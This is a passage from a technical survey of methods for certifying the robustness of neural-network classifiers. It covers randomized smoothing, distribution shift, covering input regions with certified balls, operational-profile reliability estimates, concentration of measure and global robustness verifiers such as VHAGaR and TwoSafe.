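The guarantee covers an attacker only if the starting input is random and the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise. An attacker who can choose the starting input can search for one that the proxy wrongly approves and use it repeatedly. An attacker can also resubmit a rejected input, since each new draw of noise gives it another chance of approval. The system would have to limit retries, because the guarantee covers one evaluation per input.

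Held-out data are easy to misuse in these methods. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, study conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. They found that an earlier guarantee on how often these sets contain the true label under attack has an error similar to overfitting, and that a later paper has the same error. They avoid it by measuring the effect of attacks on an evaluation set not used for calibration. Their bounds hold for all attack sizes ε at once, so users do not have to fix ε in advance.

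### When the distribution changes

All of these results assume that future inputs come from the same distribution D as the tested ones. Certificates can relax this assumption if the inputs change only a little on average. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs from one must be moved to obtain the other. Suppose that a share c of inputs from D are correctly classified and certified at radius r, that the new distribution lies within Wasserstein distance w of D, and that moving an input does not change its label.

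A certified input can become misclassified only if it moves by at least r. By Markov's inequality, at most a share w/r of the inputs can move that far, so

accuracy on the new distribution ≥ c − w/r.

With c = 0.62, r = 0.5 and w = 0.05, the accuracy is at least 52 percent. The worst case is a shift that leaves 90 percent of the inputs unchanged and moves the other 10 percent by 0.5, just far enough to change their labels.

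Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtain bounds of this kind from randomized smoothing. Let a(x) be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of x correctly. With normal noise, moving x by a distance d can reduce a(x) by at most

ψ(d) = 2Φ( d / 2σ ) − 1.

The function ψ is concave for d ≥ 0, so for a given average distance, the bound on the average loss is largest when all inputs move equally far. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is at most ψ of the average distance, and therefore at most ψ(w). For σ = 0.5 and w = 0.05, ψ(w) is about 0.04, so if noisy predictions are correct 70 percent of the time on D, they are correct at least 66 percent of the time on the shifted distribution. This result applies to the average accuracy of single noisy predictions, not to the accuracy of the majority vote.

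Someone still has to supply w, because a test set from D contains no information about how far future inputs will drift. Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by changes such as colour shifts or brightness, and a limit on these may be easier to justify than a limit on arbitrary pixel changes. A change in the mix of inputs, such as more photographs taken at night, can produce a large Wasserstein distance even if each kind of photograph looks the same as before. For a proxy certificate, Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend recalibrating in such cases by running the more computationally demanding certificate on a few recent unlabeled inputs and computing a new threshold.

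## From points to regions of the input space

Unlike the bounds in the previous section, a claim about a region doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, because it applies to every input in the region, however rare. The most direct way to prove such a claim is to cover the region with certified balls.

### Covering a region

Suppose a verifier has certified balls around the centres c₁, …, c_N, the network gives every centre the label k, and the balls together cover a region A. Then the network gives the label k to every point of A, because the certificate for any ball containing the point guarantees that it has the same label as the ball's centre.

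Two certified balls that overlap must have the same label, so a finite set of them can't cover a connected region that contains a decision boundary. In the running example, one ball with centre 0.755 and radius 0.245 covers the interval from 0.51 to 1, but no finite set covers the interval from 0 to 1, because the radii of the balls shrink to zero as their centres approach 0.5.

In l∞ distance, a ball of radius δ is a cube with sides of length 2δ. Covering the unit cube in n dimensions therefore takes

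N = ⌈1/(2δ)⌉ⁿ

balls, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 5 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 10⁵. At one second per ball, a single processor would need about 28 hours. With 784 inputs and δ = 0.1, it is 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. A cleverer arrangement doesn't help, because each ball fills only 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube's volume. Even certified balls with a radius of 0.25, which is very large for an image classifier, would leave about 10²³⁶ to check.

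The method is practical for small control networks. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, use it for networks with numerical outputs. They divide the input region into cubes, run the network at the centre of each, and bound how far any output can move within the cube. They compute this bound layer by layer, finding the largest and smallest weighted sum each unit can have under the permitted changes to its inputs. Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease, so the unit's output changes most at one of these two extremes. The largest change of any unit in the layer then becomes the permitted change for every input to the next layer. This bound is looser than the one from interval arithmetic, which keeps a separate range for each unit, but using smaller cubes can compensate.

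Xiang and colleagues tested a network that predicts where the end of a robot arm will be from the angles of its two joints. They trained it on angles between 75 and 105 degrees and wanted to prove that its output stays within a safe rectangle for all angles between 60 and 120 degrees. The proof failed when they covered this region with cubes of radius 0.05 radians, although 5,000 random inputs produced no unsafe output. It succeeded with a radius of 0.02. The finer cover takes 27² = 729 cubes instead of 11² = 121, which is still a small number because the input has only two dimensions.

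Images pose another obstacle besides the number of balls. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones. Most of the 10⁵⁴⁸ balls would contain only noise, for which no label is correct. Anyone who wants to make a claim about a region of images therefore has to choose one that is smaller than the whole input space and contains the inputs of interest.

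### Regions built from clusters of data

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, let labelled data determine the regions:

1. Run k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, with as many clusters as there are labels.
2. Split every cluster that contains more than one label in the same way, and repeat until each cluster has a single label.
3. Around the centre of each cluster, take a ball whose radius is the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre.
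4. For each wrong label in turn, ask a verifier whether any point in the ball gives that label at least as high a score as the cluster's own label.

The radius is the average distance rather than the largest because the outer parts of a cluster contain few data points and may belong to another class. If the verifier rules out every wrong label, the network's decision is constant on the ball. Ruling out only some wrong labels can also be useful. For example, a proof that a traffic-light classifier never mistakes red for green within the ball is valuable even if the classifier sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

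Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified with Reluplex. They grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs, each with five coordinates, and got 7,100 clusters of more than one point. They then ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. It proved 18 clusters safe against every wrong label and 9 against some of them, ran out of time on 3, and found counterexamples in 6. These outcomes account for only 36 of the 40 clusters. The network's developers accepted the counterexamples in 4 of the 6 clusters as real errors, but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

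The proofs cover only a small part of the input space. The clusters were l2 balls, but Reluplex can't express Euclidean distance, so it searched smaller l1 balls of the same radius. In five dimensions, an l1 ball fills about 5 percent of the l2 ball around it. Any counterexample in the l1 ball is valid for the full cluster, but a proof applies only to the l1 ball. Only 18 of the 7,100 clusters have such a proof, and nothing has been proved about the space between clusters.

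On MNIST, none of the ten densest clusters was safe. Reluplex found a counterexample for every wrong label in eight of them, and for all but one wrong label in the other two. A ball wide enough to hold a typical member of a digit cluster is apparently far too large for an ordinarily trained network to be robust across it.

The method also assumes that all points in the ball really belong to the same class, which no verifier can check. If the data are unrepresentative, the cluster and the network may have the same wrong label, and the proof will still succeed.

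SAFESCAD, a project on sharing control between a driver and an automated car, adapted the method. In the project's guidance, *Verification of the learned model* (Grese and Pasareanu) recommends searching for the largest radius that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can verify around each cluster centre, instead of fixing the radius in advance. The verified balls can then serve as guards at runtime. The system computes each input's distance to the nearest centres, and if the input lies inside a verified ball, its label is the one proven for that ball. This takes almost no computation because the proofs are already finished.

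A guard is only useful if inputs fall inside it often enough, and in high dimensions they may not. Suppose the points in a cluster have 784 coordinates, each varying independently around the centre with standard deviation σ. Nearly all the points then lie about 28σ from the centre. A guard with a verified radius of 25σ, almost 90 percent of that distance, would contain only about one input in 100,000. Real clusters are less evenly spread, so the effect is weaker, but an assessor should still measure the share of fresh inputs that the guards cover, with a confidence limit like the one in the previous section.

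### The range of a simulator

Girard-Satabin and colleagues define the region through a simulator instead of through data. Let g be the simulator, which turns a list of settings s into an image g(s). For a driving simulator, s contains the positions of the pedestrians, the weather, the shape of the road and so on. The claim to prove is

for all s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s))),

where S is the set of permitted settings and Φ is the required property, for example that the network detects every pedestrian. The region is thus the set of all images that the simulator can produce.

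This solves two of the problems with pixel space. The region contains no meaningless noise, and the correct answer is known for each image because the settings include it. The dimension can also be lower. If a simulator has only five settings, a cover at radius 0.05 again needs 10⁵ cells, however many pixels the images have. But each cell is harder to certify, because a small change in a setting can alter many pixels by a large amount. Moving a pedestrian slightly to the left, for example, changes every pixel along the pedestrian's outline.

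The verifier has to handle f and g together as one function, which is difficult if g is large graphics software. Girard-Satabin and colleagues demonstrate the approach only on a toy driving problem and say that a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings. The proof also doesn't cover scenes that the simulator can't produce. They cite as a hard case a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A simulator without such lighting would not have exposed the problem.

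Li and colleagues chose the probabilistic program mentioned in the previous section for similar reasons. They argue that a generator should concentrate on inputs that people find meaningful, avoid the true boundaries between classes, and produce samples quickly. Because they only draw samples from it, their generator can be much more complicated than one a verifier has to analyse.

### Bounding the volume on which a property holds

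When a property fails somewhere in a region, it may be more useful to know how much of the region satisfies the property than to have only a yes-or-no answer. Preimage approximation starts from a condition on the output, such as "the label is positive", and computes a set of inputs whose outputs are certain to satisfy it. Counting methods report only the size of that set.

Both can work by repeated splitting, as in the running example. If we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds, a verifier that keeps linear expressions in x proves that the output is negative on the left third and positive on the right third, but leaves the middle undecided. So the output is positive on between 1/3 and 2/3 of the interval. Cutting the middle third the same way narrows this to between 4/9 and 5/9, and each further round reduces the undecided part to a third of its size.

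Splitting saves work because only the cells the verifier can't decide need further cuts. In one dimension there is one such cell per round, but in n dimensions the decision boundary is a surface that runs through many cells. If a flat boundary parallel to one face crosses the 5-input cube with ten cells per side, it passes through 10⁴ of the 10⁵ cells. The exponent drops from n to n − 1, which helps with 5 inputs but makes no practical difference with 784. Exact counting is also at least as hard as ordinary verification, because anyone who knows how many inputs violate a property also knows whether any do.

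Another weakness of basing decisions on volume is that it weights all parts of the region equally, although a system may receive most of its inputs from a small part of it.

### Weighting each cell by how often it occurs

Software engineers use the term operational profile for the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine it with measurements of robustness in small cells. They cut the input space into m cells, each small enough to have a single true label. Let λᵢ be the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from cell i, and Opᵢ the probability that an input in use falls in that cell. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

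λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

For example, the running network's label changes at 0.5. If the true label changes at 0.52, the network is wrong between 0.5 and 0.52. The last two columns give Opᵢ for two patterns of use.

| Cell | True label | λᵢ | Opᵢ, uniform use | Opᵢ, more use near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.48 | negative | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | negative | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
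| 0.52 to 1 | positive | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Failure probability λ | | | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The same network fails on 2 percent of inputs in one setting and 10 percent in the other. A verifier can help calculate such rates by bounding λᵢ, the probability of failure within cell i. If it proves that the network assigns the correct label on 90 percent of the cell, and inputs are uniformly distributed within the cell, then λᵢ is at most 0.1.

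Zhao and colleagues estimate Opᵢ by placing a smooth bump on each data point and adding up the bumps, and they estimate λᵢ by testing random inputs in the cell. They choose the cell size from the smallest distance between two data points with different labels. A cell's true label is the label of the data inside it. If the cell is empty, they take a majority vote of the network's predictions for random points in it. If it contains data with different labels, they set λᵢ to 1, the worst case.

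The vote in empty cells is the weakest step. Suppose a narrower cell in the example above ran from 0.5 to 0.52 and contained no data. All of the network's votes would go to the wrong label, so the cell's estimated failure probability would be zero.

The results suggest that this matters. On three sets of points in the unit square, Zhao and colleagues obtained these figures:

| Data set | Cells | Test error | Estimated λ |
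|---|---|---|---|
| Points from an industry challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the lower values of λ to the robustness of the networks. But they also assume that the data are a random sample from the operational profile, which makes the test error an unbiased estimate of λ. The two estimates should then differ only by sampling error, and a tenfold difference is hard to explain that way unless the test set was tiny. The gap is largest where the data are sparse and empty cells are most common, as one would expect if the vote hides errors.

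The reported confidence limits may also be wrong. The formula for a 97.5 percent upper limit adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The reported variance for the industry data is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the limit should be about 0.88 percent, but the reported limit is 0.49 percent. Either the variance column actually contains standard deviations, or the limit is much too low. The variance formula also treats all the λᵢ and Opᵢ as independent, which can't be exactly right because the Opᵢ add up to one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify and regard it as a first approximation.

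With images, several of the assumptions fail at once:

- The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, so almost every cell is empty and its label depends on the vote.
- Developers often collect equal numbers of examples for each class, so the data don't represent the frequencies in use. (Unlabelled recordings from the real setting can correct this.)
- Density estimates from a limited number of points become unreliable in high dimensions.
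- Inputs within a cell may not be uniform, since real variation in lighting, for example, follows its own distribution.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image to a short code, with 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided the space of codes into cells. They tested only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, which took about 20 and 43 hours. They estimated failure probabilities of 3.7 percent for MNIST and 23.4 percent for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.4 and 8.5 percent. They gave no variance for these estimates, so there is no upper limit either.

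To be cautious, an assessor can count every input in an untested cell as a failure. If the tested cells account for 99 percent of use, this adds one percentage point to λ, so the assessor can't claim a failure rate below 1 percent without testing more cells. The calculation is most credible for systems with a few inputs and plenty of labelled data, where a full cover is also possible.

### From the size of the error set to the distance from it

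One can also start from the inputs that the network misclassifies and ask how far a typical input is from them, instead of extending certificates outwards from correctly classified inputs. In high dimensions, even a small set of misclassified inputs can lie close to most inputs, a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

The clearest case is a normal distribution. Let X have n independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let E be any set with probability μ, and let E_ε be the set of all points within l2 distance ε of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

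P( X in E_ε ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε ).

If E is the network's error set and μ = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. At ε = 2.33 the right side is Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. At ε = 4.65 the bound rises to 99 percent. The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, but the typical norm of X grows with it. In 784 dimensions that norm is 28, so changing a typical input by one twelfth of its norm is enough to turn it into an error.

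The inequality is exact when E is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape with the same probability has at least as many inputs nearby. For example, a ball around the origin that contains 1 percent of the inputs has a radius of about 26.4, and half of all inputs lie within about 1.6 of it. The half-space is also the worst case that determines the certified radius in randomized smoothing.

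Reducing the error rate increases the distance only slowly. To raise the distance from 2.33 to 4.65, a developer would have to reduce the error rate from 1 percent to less than two in a million.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this relationship on an artificial problem. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. For the inner sphere, they prove that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate. With a 1 percent error rate, this is about 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. (*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies an isoperimetric inequality to classifiers on a sphere as well, with bounds that hold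 for any shape of class boundary.)

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random starting points. By the rule of three, zero errors in 10 million inputs implies an error rate below about 3 in 10 million, and under the theorem, errors that rare can still lie this close to a typical input. Gilmer and colleagues also trained three architectures on different amounts of data and found that the average distance was always close to the theoretical maximum for the measured error rate, so on this problem errors can be moved much further from typical inputs only by reducing the error rate.

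The theorem doesn't apply when the error set is empty, so it doesn't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. A simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it had an estimated error rate of at most 10⁻¹¹, but most of its 500 coefficients were still outside the range that perfect accuracy requires.

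### How much concentration explains for real images

Photographs are not normally distributed, and they vary much more in some directions than in others. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the inequality to normal distributions with unequal variation. For l2 distance, it replaces ε with ε/s, where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. If s = 3, the median distance from an input to a 1 percent error set can be as large as 7, instead of 2.33, because an error set at the far end of the most variable direction is far from most of the data.

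Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space along a direction of high variation in MNIST. It contained 1 percent of the images, and the average distance from an image to the half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance from an image to the network's errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow errors about five times further away than this network's.

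Later work measured this limit, called the intrinsic robustness, more systematically. For a given ε and error rate α, it is the largest share of inputs that any classifier with an error rate of at least α can keep more than ε away from its errors. Researchers estimate it from data by searching for a set that contains a share α of the inputs and has as few inputs as possible within ε of it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that in most settings the best trained networks were far below the limit. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) used a generative model in place of the unknown image distribution and also found a large gap.

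Prescott and colleagues restricted the search to half-spaces, for which the distance to any point has an exact formula. For CIFAR-10 with l∞ changes of up to 8/255, this raised the estimated limit from about 82 percent to above 93 percent. The three CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues attacked were robust on at most 27 percent of images at this ε, so concentration can account for only a small part of their failures. However, a high limit doesn't show that anyone can train a network to reach it, because the best error set in the search need not resemble the errors of any classifier that learns from data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that an informative limit has to take the labels into account as well as the inputs.

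The normal distribution is exactly right for one realistic set of inputs, the copies of an image made by adding normal noise to it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the inequality to these copies. If the network misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of them, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1 puts at least half of the noisy copies within about 0.23 of an error.

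An assessor can obtain this upper bound on robustness by sampling, without running an attack. If 100 of 10,000 noisy copies are misclassified, the true error rate is at least 0.84 percent with 95 percent confidence, so at least half of the copies lie within 2.39σ of an error. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the original image may be closer to the nearest error or further from it. However, Ford and colleagues found in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that the distance from most original images to the nearest error was also close to the value for a flat boundary.

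One recommended check on a claimed defence is to measure the network's errors in noise. Several published ImageNet defences that had only masked the gradients did not make the network more accurate in noise. The check can miss real improvements, since adversarial training made one MNIST network more robust to small changes without making it more accurate in noise. A defence that fails the check needs closer examination but may still be effective.

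## Requirements that cover every possible input

The strictest robustness requirement is that f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs within ε of each other. No useful classifier satisfies it, so researchers have weakened it in ways that still cover the whole input space. Some versions limit the change in the scores instead of the label, and others exclude inputs with a small margin. Verifiers can now prove some of these weaker requirements for networks with a few hundred hidden units.

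### Why the plain requirement fails

Let a be an image that the network labels as a 3 and b an image that it labels as an 8. Blend one into the other in N equal steps:

pᵢ = a + (i/N) · (b − a), for i = 0, 1, …, N.

Each step has length d(a, b)/N, which is at most ε once N is large enough. Because a and b have different labels, at least one step must change the label, and the images before and after that step are within ε of each other. With pixels between 0 and 1, the l∞ distance between a and b is at most 1, so ten steps are enough for ε = 0.1.

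The proof's only assumptions about the network are that it gives each input exactly one label and uses at least two labels. The proof also assumes that the blended images count as inputs, but any chain of permitted inputs from a to b would work if neighbours in the chain are at most ε apart. A connected input space contains such a chain for every ε above zero.

Without a chain, the requirement can hold. If pixels take only the values 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on, chains exist in l∞ for any ε of at least 1/255. For a smaller ε, each ball contains only one valid image, so the requirement holds trivially. Categorical features can also break the chain. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier fairness verifiers that divide the input space by category and compare only inputs in the same part. The requirement then allows the class to differ between parts but not within one, which rules out any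 classifier whose continuous inputs affect the class. The proof also doesn't apply to a network that may abstain, because a band of inputs on which it abstains can separate the classes. A Lipschitz bound can set the width of this band.

The proof doesn't rule out robustness on realistic data, since the blends between a 3 and an 8 may never occur in use. Suppose the inputs that occur form one set per class, and any two of these sets are more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then give every input the label of the nearest set. If x belongs to class k and x′ is within ε of x, then x′ is at most ε from the set for class k and more than ε from every other set, so it also gets label k. This classifier is accurate and robust at every input that occurs, and its decision boundary runs through the gaps between the sets.

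Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that common image datasets are separated in this way. Risse and colleagues found an l∞ distance of 0.27 between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes, which supports this claim because 2ε is about 0.06 for the usual ε of 8/255. However, a finite sample can miss closer pairs, and training may not find a robust classifier even if one exists.

The running example changes its label at 0.5. If its inputs come only from the intervals 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, then for any ε below 0.1 it is robust at every input that occurs. On the full interval from 0 to 1, the plain requirement fails for every ε above zero.

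### Limiting the change in the scores

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, keep every pair of close inputs but no longer require the labels to agree. For all x and x′ in a region D, and for every class i, they require that

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x′)| < η.

Two inputs on either side of a decision boundary may have different labels as long as their scores are similar. The same ε and η apply to the whole region. Local robustness requires a separate ε for each input, because an input deep inside a class should have a large radius, while one near the boundary can only have a small one.

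The requirement suits networks that output numbers instead of labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not lead to drastically different control actions.

This requirement is less satisfactory for classifiers because, as Izza and Marques-Silva object, inputs with only slightly different scores can still belong to different classes. In the running example with ε = 0.005, the score s never changes by more than 0.5, but the inputs 0.4975 and 0.5025 have different labels. The half-margin argument partly answers this objection. If every score changes by less than η, the label can't change at any input with a margin of at least 2η. This threshold can be much higher than necessary, because the scores may change most where the margin is already large.

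### Requiring a minimum margin

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* applies the requirement directly to the margin. For every x and every x′ in its perturbation set,

if m(x) ≥ δ, then f(x′) = f(x).

The aim is to find δ_min, the smallest δ for which this holds. The paper defines δ_min separately for each class, so it can be higher for the digit 2 than for the digit 7. A targeted version rules out only one specified wrong class, for a designer who can accept the network mistaking a dog for a cat but not for a truck. The perturbation set can be an l∞ ball or a range of changes such as shifts, brightness adjustments or a blackened patch.

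Once someone has computed δ_min, a user can check a new input with one forward pass. If the input's margin is at least δ_min, the label is constant over the whole perturbation set. With an l∞ ball, this works even when an attacker has already changed the input, because the original is within ε of the input the user received and therefore has the same label.

In the running example with ε = 0.005, an input whose score has a magnitude above 0.5 is more than 0.005 from the boundary, so a change of at most ε can't flip its label. At x = 0.495 the magnitude is exactly 0.5, and a change of 0.005 flips the label. The threshold is therefore 0.5, or strictly speaking any value above it. If inputs are uniformly distributed, 99 percent of them have scores with a magnitude above 0.5.

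At ε = 0.05, no useful threshold exists. The input 0.48 has a score of −1, the largest magnitude the network produces, but is only 0.02 from the boundary. The requirement holds for δ = 1.1, but only vacuously, because no input has a margin that large. The margin doesn't help here because it stops growing at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary. If the inputs come only from the two separated intervals above, all of them are robust at this ε.

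### Requiring high confidence at both inputs

Athavale and colleagues introduced a similar requirement in 2024 that uses the highest softmax probability, conf(x), instead of the margin. For all x and x′,

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then f(x′) = f(x).

A probability above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), because no other class can have a probability above 1 − τ. For τ = 0.8, the margin is above ln 4, or about 1.39. With two classes, the two requirements are equivalent.

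This version is one-sided, since only x must have high confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider it stricter than many applications need. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a dog with 95 percent confidence and a slightly changed copy as a cat with 60 percent. A system that refers every answer below 80 percent to a person would never act on the second answer. They therefore propose a symmetric version:

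if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then f(x′) = f(x).

The one-sided version implies the symmetric one for the same ε and τ, but not vice versa. The running example shows how much they can differ. The table gives the score magnitude that inputs must exceed for each version to hold.

| ε | Largest change in s | One-sided threshold | Symmetric threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
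| 0.015 | 1.5 | none attainable | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 2 | none attainable | none attainable |

At ε = 0.005, two inputs with different labels can't both have magnitudes above 0.25, because their scores would then be more than 0.5 apart, which is impossible for inputs this close. At ε = 0.015, an attacker can move the input 0.486, where the magnitude is 1, across the boundary, so the one-sided version fails at every attainable threshold. But the attacker can move it only as far as 0.501, where the magnitude is 0.1, so the symmetric version doesn't count this as a failure. At ε = 0.05, the inputs 0.48 and 0.52 both have magnitude 1 and different labels.

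The symmetric version does not protect against an attacker who can start from a borderline input. Suppose ε = 0.005 and a system accepts answers with a magnitude above 0.25 and refers the rest to a person. The input 0.499 has a score of −0.1, so the system refers it to a person. If the attacker moves it to 0.504, the score is 0.4 and the system accepts a positive label. The symmetric requirement still holds because the original answer had low confidence, and the requirement only rules out changing one accepted answer into a different accepted answer. A system that must also prevent this attack needs the one-sided version with its higher threshold of 0.5.

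### Why a verifier needs two copies of the network

A local check fixes x, so its label is known and the verifier searches only over x′. In a requirement for all inputs, x also varies, so the verifier uses two copies of the network's equations, one for x and one for x′, linked by the condition d(x, x′) ≤ ε. This technique is called self-composition. The verifier then searches for a pair that violates the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds.

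The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. A local check with 20 undecided units has at most 2²⁰ combinations of on and off, or about a million. Two copies have up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

In a larger input region, more ReLUs can also be either on or off. In the running example, both ReLUs are on for every x within 0.1 of 0.8, so a local check has only one case. When x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, each ReLU in each copy can be on or off, which gives up to 16 combinations. For these two reasons, Katz and colleagues could use Reluplex to check local robustness on networks with several hundred nodes, but could check a requirement for all inputs only on networks with a few dozen.

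They suggested that, for the time being, researchers should fix x and limit how much the scores can change around it. Even with x fixed, the time needed for a check varies widely. At one input of a collision-avoidance network, Reluplex needed 5 seconds to find a score change of 0.01 or more. Proving that no change reached 0.03 at the same input took more than ten hours on one machine, or about two and a half hours on five.

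Bounding each copy separately also gives too loose a bound. In the running example with ε = 0.005, each score can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of 2, although the true maximum is 0.5. Tracking the differences between the copies through the network lowers the bound to 1. The inputs to each ReLU differ by at most 0.005 between the copies, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its outputs also differ by at most 0.005. The difference in scores is 100 times one of these output differences minus 100 times the other, so it is at most 1. Recent verifiers use this link between the copies in different ways.

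### Mixed-integer search for the smallest safe margin

VHAGaR, the verifier from *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, computes bounds on δ_min. Solvers for mixed-integer programs can't handle a condition on all pairs from a continuous space, so VHAGaR searches for violations instead:

maximize δ, subject to m(x) ≥ δ for some x that a permitted perturbation can move out of its class.

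The result is the largest margin at which the network still fails, and δ_min is the next larger number the computer can represent. VHAGaR describes each copy of the network with the same equations Tjeng and colleagues used for local checks.

The solver narrows the range of possible values for δ_min. Each failing pair gives a lower bound, and the solver's relaxations give an upper bound. If a user stops the search when the bounds are 4 and 6, the user knows that all inputs with a margin above 6 are safe and that at least one input with a margin of 4 or more is not. The user doesn't know whether a threshold between 4 and 6 would be high enough.

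VHAGaR reduces the search by using relations between the two copies. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel of a 4 × 4 image, the other 15 pixels are the same in both copies. In a small network from the paper, three of the four units in the first layer don't use the blackened pixel, so they have the same value in both copies and need only one on-off variable each. The fourth can't be larger in the perturbed copy, which rules out further combinations.

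The lower bound comes partly from a modified adversarial attack. An ordinary attack starts from a given input, but this one also has to find the input. VHAGaR starts with inputs whose margins span a wide range and follows gradients to increase those margins while keeping the perturbed versions misclassified. The solver takes its starting bound from the best result and looks first at the on-off states that most of the resulting inputs share.

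On a network with 540 neurons, the basic encoding still left a large gap between the bounds after ten minutes. With the relations and the attack, the bounds met within 72 seconds. Across several image classifiers with a three-hour limit, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These gaps are in units of the network's scores, and multiplying all the scores by ten makes the gap ten times as large without changing any decision. A gap of 1.9 is therefore small only if the network's margins are much larger.

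One experiment shows the risk of estimating δ_min from samples. The perturbation blackened a 3 × 3 square at the centre of an MNIST image, and the requirement was that no image confidently classified as a 2 should become classified as a 3. VHAGaR computed δ_min exactly. Two sampling methods, one using dataset images and the other random inputs, found failures only at confidence levels up to about a third of δ_min. A user who treated the sampled value as a safe threshold would have trusted some inputs that can fail.

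### Following the difference between two runs

TwoSafe, the verifier by Athavale and colleagues, follows pairs of inputs through the network together. It describes sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and several fixed directions, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For the running example with ε = 0.005, the starting sets are

x = 0.5 + 0.4975 · e₁ + 0.0025 · e₂,

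x′ = 0.5 + 0.4975 · e₁ + 0.0025 · e₃,

x − x′ = 0.0025 · (e₂ − e₃),

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The shared term in e₁ moves both inputs along the interval, and the other two terms separate them by up to 0.005. Athavale and colleagues prove that this form describes exactly the pairs in the interval that are within ε of each other.

x and x′ must share some of their terms but not all. If they shared all of them, they would always be equal, and the proof would not cover the pairs that matter. Sharing none would allow them to be 1 apart, which would make the bounds far too loose.

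TwoSafe passes all three sets through each layer. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, TwoSafe approximates the output and adds a generator for the possible error. At the end, it uses linear programs to test whether the two copies could have different labels with enough confidence. If they can't, the requirement holds. If a candidate pair is a real violation, TwoSafe reports it.

When the result is unclear, TwoSafe divides the set in two and tries again. Cutting the input range at 0.5 and checking the two halves separately would miss pairs that lie on either side of the cut, such as 0.499 and 0.501. TwoSafe instead cuts the range of a generator, so the two parts overlap slightly and every pair is in at least one of them.

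According to Athavale and colleagues, the verifier from 2024 handled at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe obtained the following results with a limit of two hours:

| Network | ε | τ | One-sided | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
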